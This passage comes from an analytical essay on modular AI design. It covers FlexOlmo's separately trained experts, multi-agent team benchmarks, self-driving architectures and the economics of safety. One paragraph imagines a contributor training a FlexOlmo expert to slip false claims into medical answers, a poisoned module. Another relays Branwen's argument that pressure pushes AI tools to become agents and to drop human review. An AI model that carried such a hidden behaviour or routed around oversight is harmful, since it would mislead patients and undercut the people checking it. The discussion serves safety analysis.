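Gradient routing still trains all the parts together. In Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, by contrast, the experts in a mixture of experts learn separately, on data their owners need not share. The process has four steps:

1. Developers train an ordinary model with 7 billion parameters on public text.
2. Each data owner copies the parts that will become an expert and trains the copy on private data. The original stays frozen beside it.
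3. Each owner also trains a list of numbers that the router will use to recognise text suited to that expert.
4. The developers combine the experts and stack their lists to form the router, with no further joint training.

The frozen model matters because experts trained entirely alone drift too far apart to work together. During training, each new expert competes for tokens only with the public model, not with the other new experts, so the developers also lower each new expert's score slightly when they combine them. A new expert then gets a token only if it has a clear advantage.

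The full FlexOlmo model has 37 billion parameters and uses 20 billion at a time. It averaged 52.4 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 42.4 for the public model. In a smaller experiment with four experts and optional tuning of the router, FlexOlmo scored 47.8. A jointly trained mixture of experts scored 46.3 when trained with the same amount of computation and 51.5 when trained on the same data, which took twice as much computation. A three-expert version of FlexOlmo took 2.5 times as much computation to run as an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model, but it also scored higher.

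Anyone can withdraw a dataset by deleting its expert, because no other expert ever trained on it. When Shi and colleagues deleted the news expert, the model became worse at writing news and changed little on other tasks. But deleting data doesn't necessarily remove an ability. The public model scored 76.0 at writing news, compared with 80.7 for the full model, even though the researchers had filtered news articles out of its training data. This matters a great deal to a government that wants a model unable to design a virus, though hardly at all to a newspaper that wants to withdraw its articles.

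Models trained on private data can still reveal some of it. Given the opening words of 10,000 documents from the mathematics collection, the combined model reproduced 0.7% of them almost exactly, and the mathematics expert alone reproduced 1.6%. The public model, which had never seen the documents, reproduced 0.1%.

Others have begun to build on FlexOlmo. Ai2's *Modular LLMs at scale* (2026) describes a Danish project that builds on it to combine institutions' expertise without pooling sensitive data. In *Train separately, merge together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) apply separate training to the later stages, when a model learns to follow instructions and use tools. Roland and colleagues list instruction training as an open problem for GRAM.

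### How the parts do as modules

The table applies the tests of specification, replacement and containment to each method, using the largest model its developers tried.

| Method | Largest model | Main cost | Specification | Replacement | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering penalty | Three layers of 64 neurons | Slow to compute for large networks | No | No | Partial |
| EMO | 14 billion parameters | About 3% of performance with an eighth of the experts | Subjects found afterwards | Removal only | Partial |
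| Weight sparsity | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | 100 to 1,000 times the computing power | Jobs found afterwards | No | Partial |
| Concept bottleneck for classifying | About 2 billion parameters | Up to 0.6 points of accuracy with the smaller RoBERTa, and concept labels | Yes, by name | One concept at a time | Only if scores don't leak |
| Concept bottleneck for writing | 8 billion parameters | Less fluent text on most datasets | For a few concepts | Concept controls only | No |
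| GRAM | 5 billion parameters | Labelled data and extra neurons | By subject | Removal only | Strong, but only during training |
| FlexOlmo | 37 billion parameters | 2.5 times the running cost with three experts | By dataset | Removal and addition | Complete during training |

GRAM and FlexOlmo specify where a part's knowledge comes from, but not what the part should do. The description "learned from virology papers" is enough for someone who wants to delete the part. However, a tester can't use it to decide whether the part's contribution to an answer is correct. Concept bottlenecks are closer to an ordinary specification because a person can check whether a concept applies, for example by reading a review and judging whether it complains about prices.

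Replacing a module is harder than removing one. Schuler and colleagues note that the interfaces between purely neural modules are often statistical, so swapping a module may require realigning the parts. FlexOlmo comes closest to supporting replacement. Shi and colleagues expanded a four-expert model to eight by adding experts trained against the same frozen model, and an owner could presumably replace an expert in the same way. Microsoft Research's *Toward modular models* expresses the hope that developers will be able to find a module trained on biased data and remove or retrain it, but says that such benefits still need substantial research.

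Training experts separately also doesn't limit what an expert can do once it is in use. As in any mixture of experts, nobody has specified what an expert's output means, and nothing checks it. If one of FlexOlmo's contributors trained an expert to insert false claims into medical answers, the expert could do so whenever the router chose it. Deleting the expert would stop this completely, but someone would first have to notice the false claims and work out which expert was responsible.

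## What modularity costs in performance

An auditor may prefer a system of separate parts, but people will use it only if it does the work well enough, as premise 5 assumes. Separating the parts inside a single network can make it far less efficient, since OpenAI's most readable models need 100 to 1,000 times the computing power of ordinary ones. Dividing a system into whole programs and models usually reduces performance much less, and sometimes it improves the results. The loss depends largely on what information the boundaries between parts cut off and how an undivided system could have used it.

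### What a boundary throws away

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). Its obstacle detector measures the distance ahead and reports it to the nearest ten metres. Its controller can brake gently, at 4 m/s², or hard, at 8 m/s². Stopping from speed *v* at deceleration *a* takes $v^2/2a$ metres, which is 50 metres for gentle braking and 25 for hard braking. The controller therefore brakes gently whenever the reported distance is 50 metres or more.

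The detector now measures 46 metres and reports 50. The controller brakes gently, and the car reaches the obstacle at

$$\sqrt{20^2-2\times4\times46}=\sqrt{32}\approx5.7\text{ m/s},$$

or about 20 km/h. Both parts have met their specifications. A single program that knew the distance was 46 metres would have braked hard and stopped with 21 metres to spare.

A better controller can't solve this, because it would still receive the same number for 46 and 54 metres. Engineers could design it to assume the worst case, but then it would brake hard at 54 metres too, when gentle braking would be enough. Reporting the distance to the nearest metre reduces the problem but requires a wider interface.

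Another solution is joint training, in which both parts learn from braking errors. The detector can then learn to send "50" when the obstacle is at least 50 metres away and "40" otherwise. These two values are enough for the right decision every time at this speed. But "40" no longer means forty metres, so an auditor can't check it against the actual distance, and a controller built for another speed couldn't use it.

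Labels can lose as much information as rounded numbers. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by the company Cruise. The taxi hit her and stopped, but its software classified the collision as a side impact, for which the planned response was to pull over. As the taxi tried to do so, it dragged her about six metres. The label "side impact" left out the fact that she was trapped under the car, though the record of it later helped investigators explain the accident.

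Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, state the general principle. Let *Y* be the right answer, *C* everything that one agent knows, and *M* a message computed from *C*. The data processing inequality, a standard theorem, gives

$$I(Y;C)\ge I(Y;M),$$

where *I* measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The best possible guess from *C* is therefore at least as good as the best possible guess from *M*. Anyone who has *C* could write the same message and then decide exactly as its receiver would.

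The theorem compares ideal readers, but real language models lose track of facts in long or cluttered texts, so a good summary can help them even though it contains less information. Tran and Kiela compared single agents with teams on questions that require several facts in sequence, giving both the same number of tokens for reasoning. The single agent was best or statistically tied for best at every budget except the smallest, 100 tokens, which was too small for useful reasoning.

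Agents can lose a great deal of information when they communicate through messages. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports an experiment in which groups of four agents made a choice, such as which candidate to hire. The facts that all four agents shared favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had private facts, and these together favoured the right one. A single agent with all the facts nearly always chose correctly. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models only 17–36% of the time.

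### The bitter lesson and the pull towards agents

*The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by the reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton, argues from history that hand-designed structure loses in the long run. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers built in their own understanding of the problem. This helped at first, but progress then levelled off, and general methods that could use more computing power overtook their systems. In a 1970s speech recognition contest, for example, statistical methods beat systems that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract.

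A hand-designed interface contains human knowledge of this kind. A detector that outputs a list of objects and positions is useful only if those are what a driver needs to know. If they are not quite the right things, more data and computing power will improve the list but won't correct the choice of what to include in it.

Sutton's lesson is a generalisation from a few fields about which methods perform best as computing gets cheaper. It doesn't cover whether people can check the resulting systems. Sutton also objects only to building in theories of how minds work, not to modularity in general. A rule that denies a hospital's record-reading module any tool for ordering drugs contains no such theory, and more computing power won't make it obsolete.

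Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, describes a pressure against another kind of boundary, the one between giving advice and acting on it. A *tool*, in this sense, produces an answer for people to use or discard, as a navigation app does, while an agent carries out the action itself. Part of his argument is economic. If a process speeds up by a factor of *s* in a fraction *p* of its work, the whole process speeds up by

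$$\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s}.$$

If human review takes half the time a task requires, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the overall speed. The reviewer may also stop being useful. In chess contests that paired people with programs, the people at first chose most of the moves, but from about 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided the games.

Branwen also argues that agents will give better answers. An agent can choose which data to examine, how long to compute and which experiment to try next, whereas a pure tool must work with what it receives. An agent can do whatever a tool does by taking no other action, if it has learned when to hold back. He expects the pressure towards agents to persist even if regulation, fear of rare disasters or worry about correlated failures slows the change.

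This is a serious difficulty for designs that rely on human approval, including Drexler's proposal that people choose among plans. It matters less when software does the checking, which may take milliseconds. The interpreter in CaMeL, an agent, checks every tool call without waiting for a person. CaMeL loses performance because it has to plan before it sees the data, which is an instance of the information problem.

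### Systems assembled from several components

In early 2024, many of the best published results came from systems with several components. *The shift from models to compound AI systems* (Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues, 2024) described programs that combined language models with search engines, calculators, databases or repeated calls to the same model. AlphaCode 2 generated up to a million candidate solutions to a programming problem, then filtered and scored them. AlphaGeometry paired a language model with a symbolic engine that checked its geometry. At Databricks, a data company, 60% of the language-model applications looked up documents before answering.

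Their economic argument used an invented example in which a model solves 30% of contest problems. Tripling its training budget might raise that to 35%, while sampling many answers and testing each might raise it to 80%. The argument applies best to tasks that have a test for good answers, such as programming. Modules are also easiest to specify for these tasks.

Components that improve results today may not be needed for long. *AI System to Model Innovation*, from Georgetown University's policy research centre CSET, treats innovations in compound systems as early signs of what later frontier models will do. A company that adds a separate planner because its model plans badly may find the planner unnecessary a year later. A component that limits access or records evidence doesn't become redundant in the same way.

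Zaharia and colleagues also wanted to train or tune the components together. For example, a search engine and a language model work better together when the model learns to write queries for that engine. Their tool DSPy adjusts each component's instructions, and sometimes its weights, to raise the whole system's score. This recovers some of the performance lost by designing the components separately, but it has the usual drawback of joint training.

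Routing among models has a different effect, because each model still receives the full request. Zaharia and colleagues report that the router FrugalGPT beat the best single service by up to 4% at the same cost, or matched it at up to 90% lower cost. That tenfold reduction is much larger than the 2.4-fold reduction Quirke and colleagues report for the same system, and both figures are best cases.

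The possible gain from routing depends on how often the models fail on the same questions. Suppose two models each answer 80% of questions correctly. If they never failed together, a perfect router could get every question right, and if their failures were independent it could reach 96%. If both fail on 12% of questions, the limit is 88%. The correlated errors described earlier therefore reduce the gain from routing as well as the value of extra checkers. Routing adds modularity with little loss of performance because it doesn't split up the hard part, the model that answers.

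### Which tasks suit a team

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tests the effect of dividing the work itself. It compares single agents with teams in 260 combinations of model, task and design, keeping the instructions, tools and computing budget the same. The four team designs differed in which agents could communicate. *Independent* agents worked alone, and a program joined their outputs. *Centralised* agents answered to a coordinator, *decentralised* agents debated with each other, and *hybrid* teams did both.

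The table gives average success rates, with each team's change expressed as a percentage of the single agent's score.

| Task | Single agent | Best team design | Worst team design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% (centralised) | +57% (independent) |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% (decentralised) | −11% (independent) |
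| Command-line work | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% (centralised) |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% (independent) |
| Planning in a game | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% (independent) |

In the financial tasks, one agent could study regulatory news while another read company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations, and the coordinator then combined their findings. In the game, an agent working alone looked up a recipe, moved the ingredients and made the object. A team divided these three steps by giving one agent the recipe and another the inventory, though both were immediately available to every agent. It used up its budget on messages about the job. Kim, Gu and colleagues call the overhead of compressing shared knowledge into messages a *coordination tax*.

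They also found that teams tended to stop helping once a single agent succeeded on about 45% of tasks. In 15 of 16 further comparisons, this rule correctly predicted whether the best team would help. The later journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), calls it a practical selection rule, not a universal principle. That caution is sensible because the full statistical model explains only about 37% of the variation in performance on held-out data. In the table, command-line work falls below the threshold, yet centralised teams did worse on it.

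The 45% rule predicted poorly in customer service. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, compared single agents with teams in which one agent talked to a simulated customer, another used the database and a third advised on policy. The team did worse in 12 of the 13 comparisons that passed their basic validity checks, and tied in the other. In two cases where the rule predicted a gain, the team scored 13 and 22 percentage points lower than the single agent. Without a budget limit, the team at best matched the single agent, while using 5.5 times as many tokens. It also didn't measurably reduce improper changes to the database, although preventing them was a main reason to separate the roles.

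A design fault probably exaggerates this result. The planning agent never saw the technical descriptions of the database tools, and the database agent failed to carry out about three quarters of the planner's orders for changes exactly as written. Parnas wanted modules to hide design decisions that other modules don't need, but this division hid information the planner needed. Even a division that looks sensible can easily have this fault.

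Comparisons that favour teams often give them more computing power than the single model. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, audited nine studies containing 123 comparisons in which a team had beaten one answer from a single model. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared when the single model could answer several times, usually with a vote on the result. In one study, single answers were right 67.0% of the time on average and debating teams 71.5%, but a simple vote among five answers reached 74.7%. Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, found that automatically designed teams consistently did worse than such votes while costing up to ten times as much.

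### Teams of copies in late 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic now sell agent teams, in which a lead agent creates subagents, gives each part of a task and assembles the results, according to *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) by Vals AI, which tests AI models. Vals AI had two models build 50 web applications, both as single agents and in teams. Teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as single agents. They scored higher in three of four comparisons and slightly lower in the other, but only one difference was statistically significant. At medium effort, using a team raised GPT-6 Sol's score from 77.6% to 84.9% and its cost per application from $1.22 to $3.07. A single Sol agent at maximum effort scored 89.0% for $4.82. A maximum-effort team of Claude Opus 5.5 agents cost $122 per application, compared with about $24 for one agent, and its higher score could have been due to chance.

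*When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Zhang, 2026) reports similar figures for building whole programs. Teams of agents gained about 1 to 5 percentage points over a single agent, at up to 3.8 times the cost. They helped more on hard tasks, partly because single agents stopped checking their work too soon. With one model, the single agent achieved most of the same gain when an added sentence told it to examine a working example of the program before starting.

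Teams do better when a job divides into many separate searches. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 45 agents with a shared forum found 266 software vulnerabilities, while agents working independently found 21. But the team used about four times as many tokens, and roughly half its discoveries lay outside the folders that the independent agents had to search. Within those folders, the team and the independent agents found about the same number of vulnerabilities per token. Only 12 discoveries overlapped, so each group found vulnerabilities that the other missed.

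These teams are only loosely modular. The lead agent writes each subagent's job during the run, so nobody can test the subagent against its specification beforehand. An engineer can limit a subagent's tools and record its messages, which provides some containment, but copies of one model share the same faults. When Anthropic asked a group of agents to build a game, 18 of 30 gave their branch of the code the same name. Agents this similar can also all make the same bad decision.

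Training a lead agent to direct subagents may make the parts of a system even more dependent on each other and harder to replace. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes how the Chinese company Moonshot trained the lead agent of Kimi K2.5 to direct up to 100 subagents, a limit it later raised to 300. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) expected such training to replace elaborate prompts as the way to build teams of agents. A lead agent trained this way may learn to give instructions that suit its usual subagents but work badly with others.

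Team performance is therefore weak support for premise 5. It shows that dividing work among copies can help, but the copies aren't parts that anyone has specified and checked. Zhang's finding that teams wrote more modular code, with more files and shorter functions, is more useful to an auditor. Programmers can specify, test and replace the parts of that code even though the models that wrote it remain opaque.

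### Self-driving cars

Engineers have been building both modular and end-to-end driving systems for decades, and the consequences of failure in driving can be measured. Zaharia and colleagues wrote in 2024 that most leading self-driving systems had several specialised components. By the end of 2025, the leading companies had become harder to classify as either modular or end-to-end.

Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driver-assistance technology, makes the most explicitly modular argument. In 2017 its researchers Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua published a set of formal driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. One gives the smallest safe gap behind another car:

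$$d=v\rho+\tfrac12a\rho^2+\frac{(v+a\rho)^2}{2b}-\frac{u^2}{2B}.$$

Here *v* and *u* are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car may accelerate at up to *a* before it responds and then brakes at *b* or harder, while the front car brakes at no more than *B*. If both cars travel at 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, *a* = 2 m/s², *b* = 4 m/s² and *B* = 8 m/s², the gap must be about 40 metres. Software can enforce this rule on any planned path, even one from an opaque network.

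The proof assumes that the car has seen the other vehicle. To address this, Mobileye builds two perception systems, one using cameras and the other using radar and *lidar*, which measures distance with lasers. If each misses a danger in one hour out of 10,000, and the misses are independent, both miss it in one hour out of 100 million. Independence is more plausible for different sensors than for copies of one language model, but heavy rain or a strangely shaped load could still cause both systems to miss a danger.

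Tesla took the opposite approach. In version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software, released to customers in early 2024, a network trained on driving video replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, argued in 2025 that engineers can't define a good interface between perception and planning. A driver may need to judge whether birds on the road want to cross it or stay there, and a list of objects is unlikely to include that. Tesla's safety argument relies on very large amounts of driving data, testing and simulation. Its network can also produce readable descriptions of the scene, but they form an interface only if the driving decision depends on them.

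Wayve, a British company, also trains a network to turn sensor data into driving decisions without detailed maps. It argues that a system with general driving skills can be adapted to new cities and car models with little extra engineering. It also bases its case for safety on learning from varied driving and on tests in simulation and on the road.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, built its service on separate learned stages for perception, prediction and planning. In December 2025 it described a hybrid design, in which the main components are trained together and exchange learned signals that people can't read. The system also produces readable descriptions of objects and roads, and a separate layer checks the planned path. Waymo's safety case combines this design with simulation, staged releases and crash statistics.

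UniAD, introduced by Hu and colleagues in 2023, is the best-known research version of such a hybrid. Its stages track other road users, map the lanes, forecast movements, predict which space will be occupied and plan a path. Each stage has its own training target and an output that people can inspect. However, the stages pass learned numbers to each other, and training also adjusts the earlier stages to reduce errors in the final plan. On recorded drives, UniAD's plans had a collision rate of 0.31%, compared with 0.71% for an earlier design that also kept readable intermediate outputs. Training for planning alone, without the intermediate targets, gave worse results. Successors such as VAD are faster because they describe the scene with simpler lines and outlines.

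UniAD suggests that readable targets can improve performance, at least when data are limited. But it was tested on recorded traffic, which doesn't react to the car's choices, and other researchers soon found that planners with little information beyond the car's own motion scored about as well on the same recordings. Fidelity also remains a problem, because an accurate lane map on the screen doesn't prove that the planner used it.

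Waymo has the strongest published safety record. A study by its own staff of 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025, found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than expected of human drivers in the same areas. For 127 million miles up to September 2025, the company put the reduction at about 90%. Both figures predate its 2026 software. They are also weak evidence about deaths, because at the American average of about 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles, only 1.6 would be expected over 127 million miles. A good average can also hide a specific fault. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because its cars had repeatedly passed stopped school buses.

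For the third quarter of 2025, Tesla reported one crash per 6.36 million miles driven with its Autopilot driver assistance, against a national average of one per 702,000 miles. But human drivers were supervising Autopilot and could prevent crashes, and people use it mostly on motorways, where crashes are rarer. Tesla began carrying taxi passengers in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee in the car. It withheld most details of its crashes from public federal records.

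These records don't show which architecture is safer. Waymo's cars have lidar, radar and detailed maps, and they drive in areas the company has chosen and prepared. Tesla customers' cars use only cameras and drive on all kinds of roads, with a person responsible for the car. Mobileye mainly supplies other manufacturers, and Wayve's public testing has largely involved safety drivers. A fair comparison would test both designs in the same car, with the same sensors and maps, on the same streets and without a supervisor. Waymo's record shows that a system with readable outputs and separate checks can perform well enough for a commercial service. But Waymo also trains its components together, so its record is much weaker evidence for fully separate modules.

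### Who would pay for lower performance

If modules make a product slower or less capable, someone has to accept the worse performance. Buyers notice speed, price and ordinary mistakes, but few can tell whether a product causes a catastrophe once in a million uses or once in ten million, and the people harmed may not be the buyers.

Suppose a task is worth $1 and a modular system does it slightly worse, so the result is worth 95 cents. The modular design lowers the chance of a failure costing $100,000 from one in a million to one in ten million. The expected saving is

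$$0.0000009\times\$100{,}000=\$0.09$$

per task, so society gains four cents from the safer design. A company that expects to pay for only half the harm saves 4.5 cents and loses five, so it chooses the monolith. If it had to pay for all the harm, it would choose the modules.

Liability can close that gap, but only if victims can prove their case and the company can pay. Both are doubtful for rare disasters, since a large enough loss would bankrupt the developer. The need for proof could even favor developers of opaque systems, because a log showing which module caused a death helps the victim's lawyers, who may have no such evidence against a monolith. The European Union's revised product liability directive, due to apply from 9 December 2026, partly addresses this problem. It covers software and lets courts presume a defect or its causal role when technical complexity makes proof excessively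 difficult. A developer with readable records would then be better placed to rebut the presumption.

Liability is easier to assign when the law specifies which company is responsible. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes an authorised company responsible for how a car drives itself, and generally protects the person in the driver's seat from prosecution for how it drives. This gives the company a reason to spend money on safety, but it may decide that lidar or a smaller operating area is better value than a modular design.

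Regulation applies before anyone is hurt, and it applies to competitors as well. Aircraft makers pay for evidence about rare failures partly because none of them can sell an uncertified airliner. A regulator could demand comparable evidence for AI that controls medical equipment or power grids, and let developers choose how to supply it. Developers would then use modules wherever they were the cheapest way to meet the requirement. The rule would be harder to apply to a general-purpose assistant, because nobody can list all its uses in advance. Developers could also still sell the faster system in countries without the rule.
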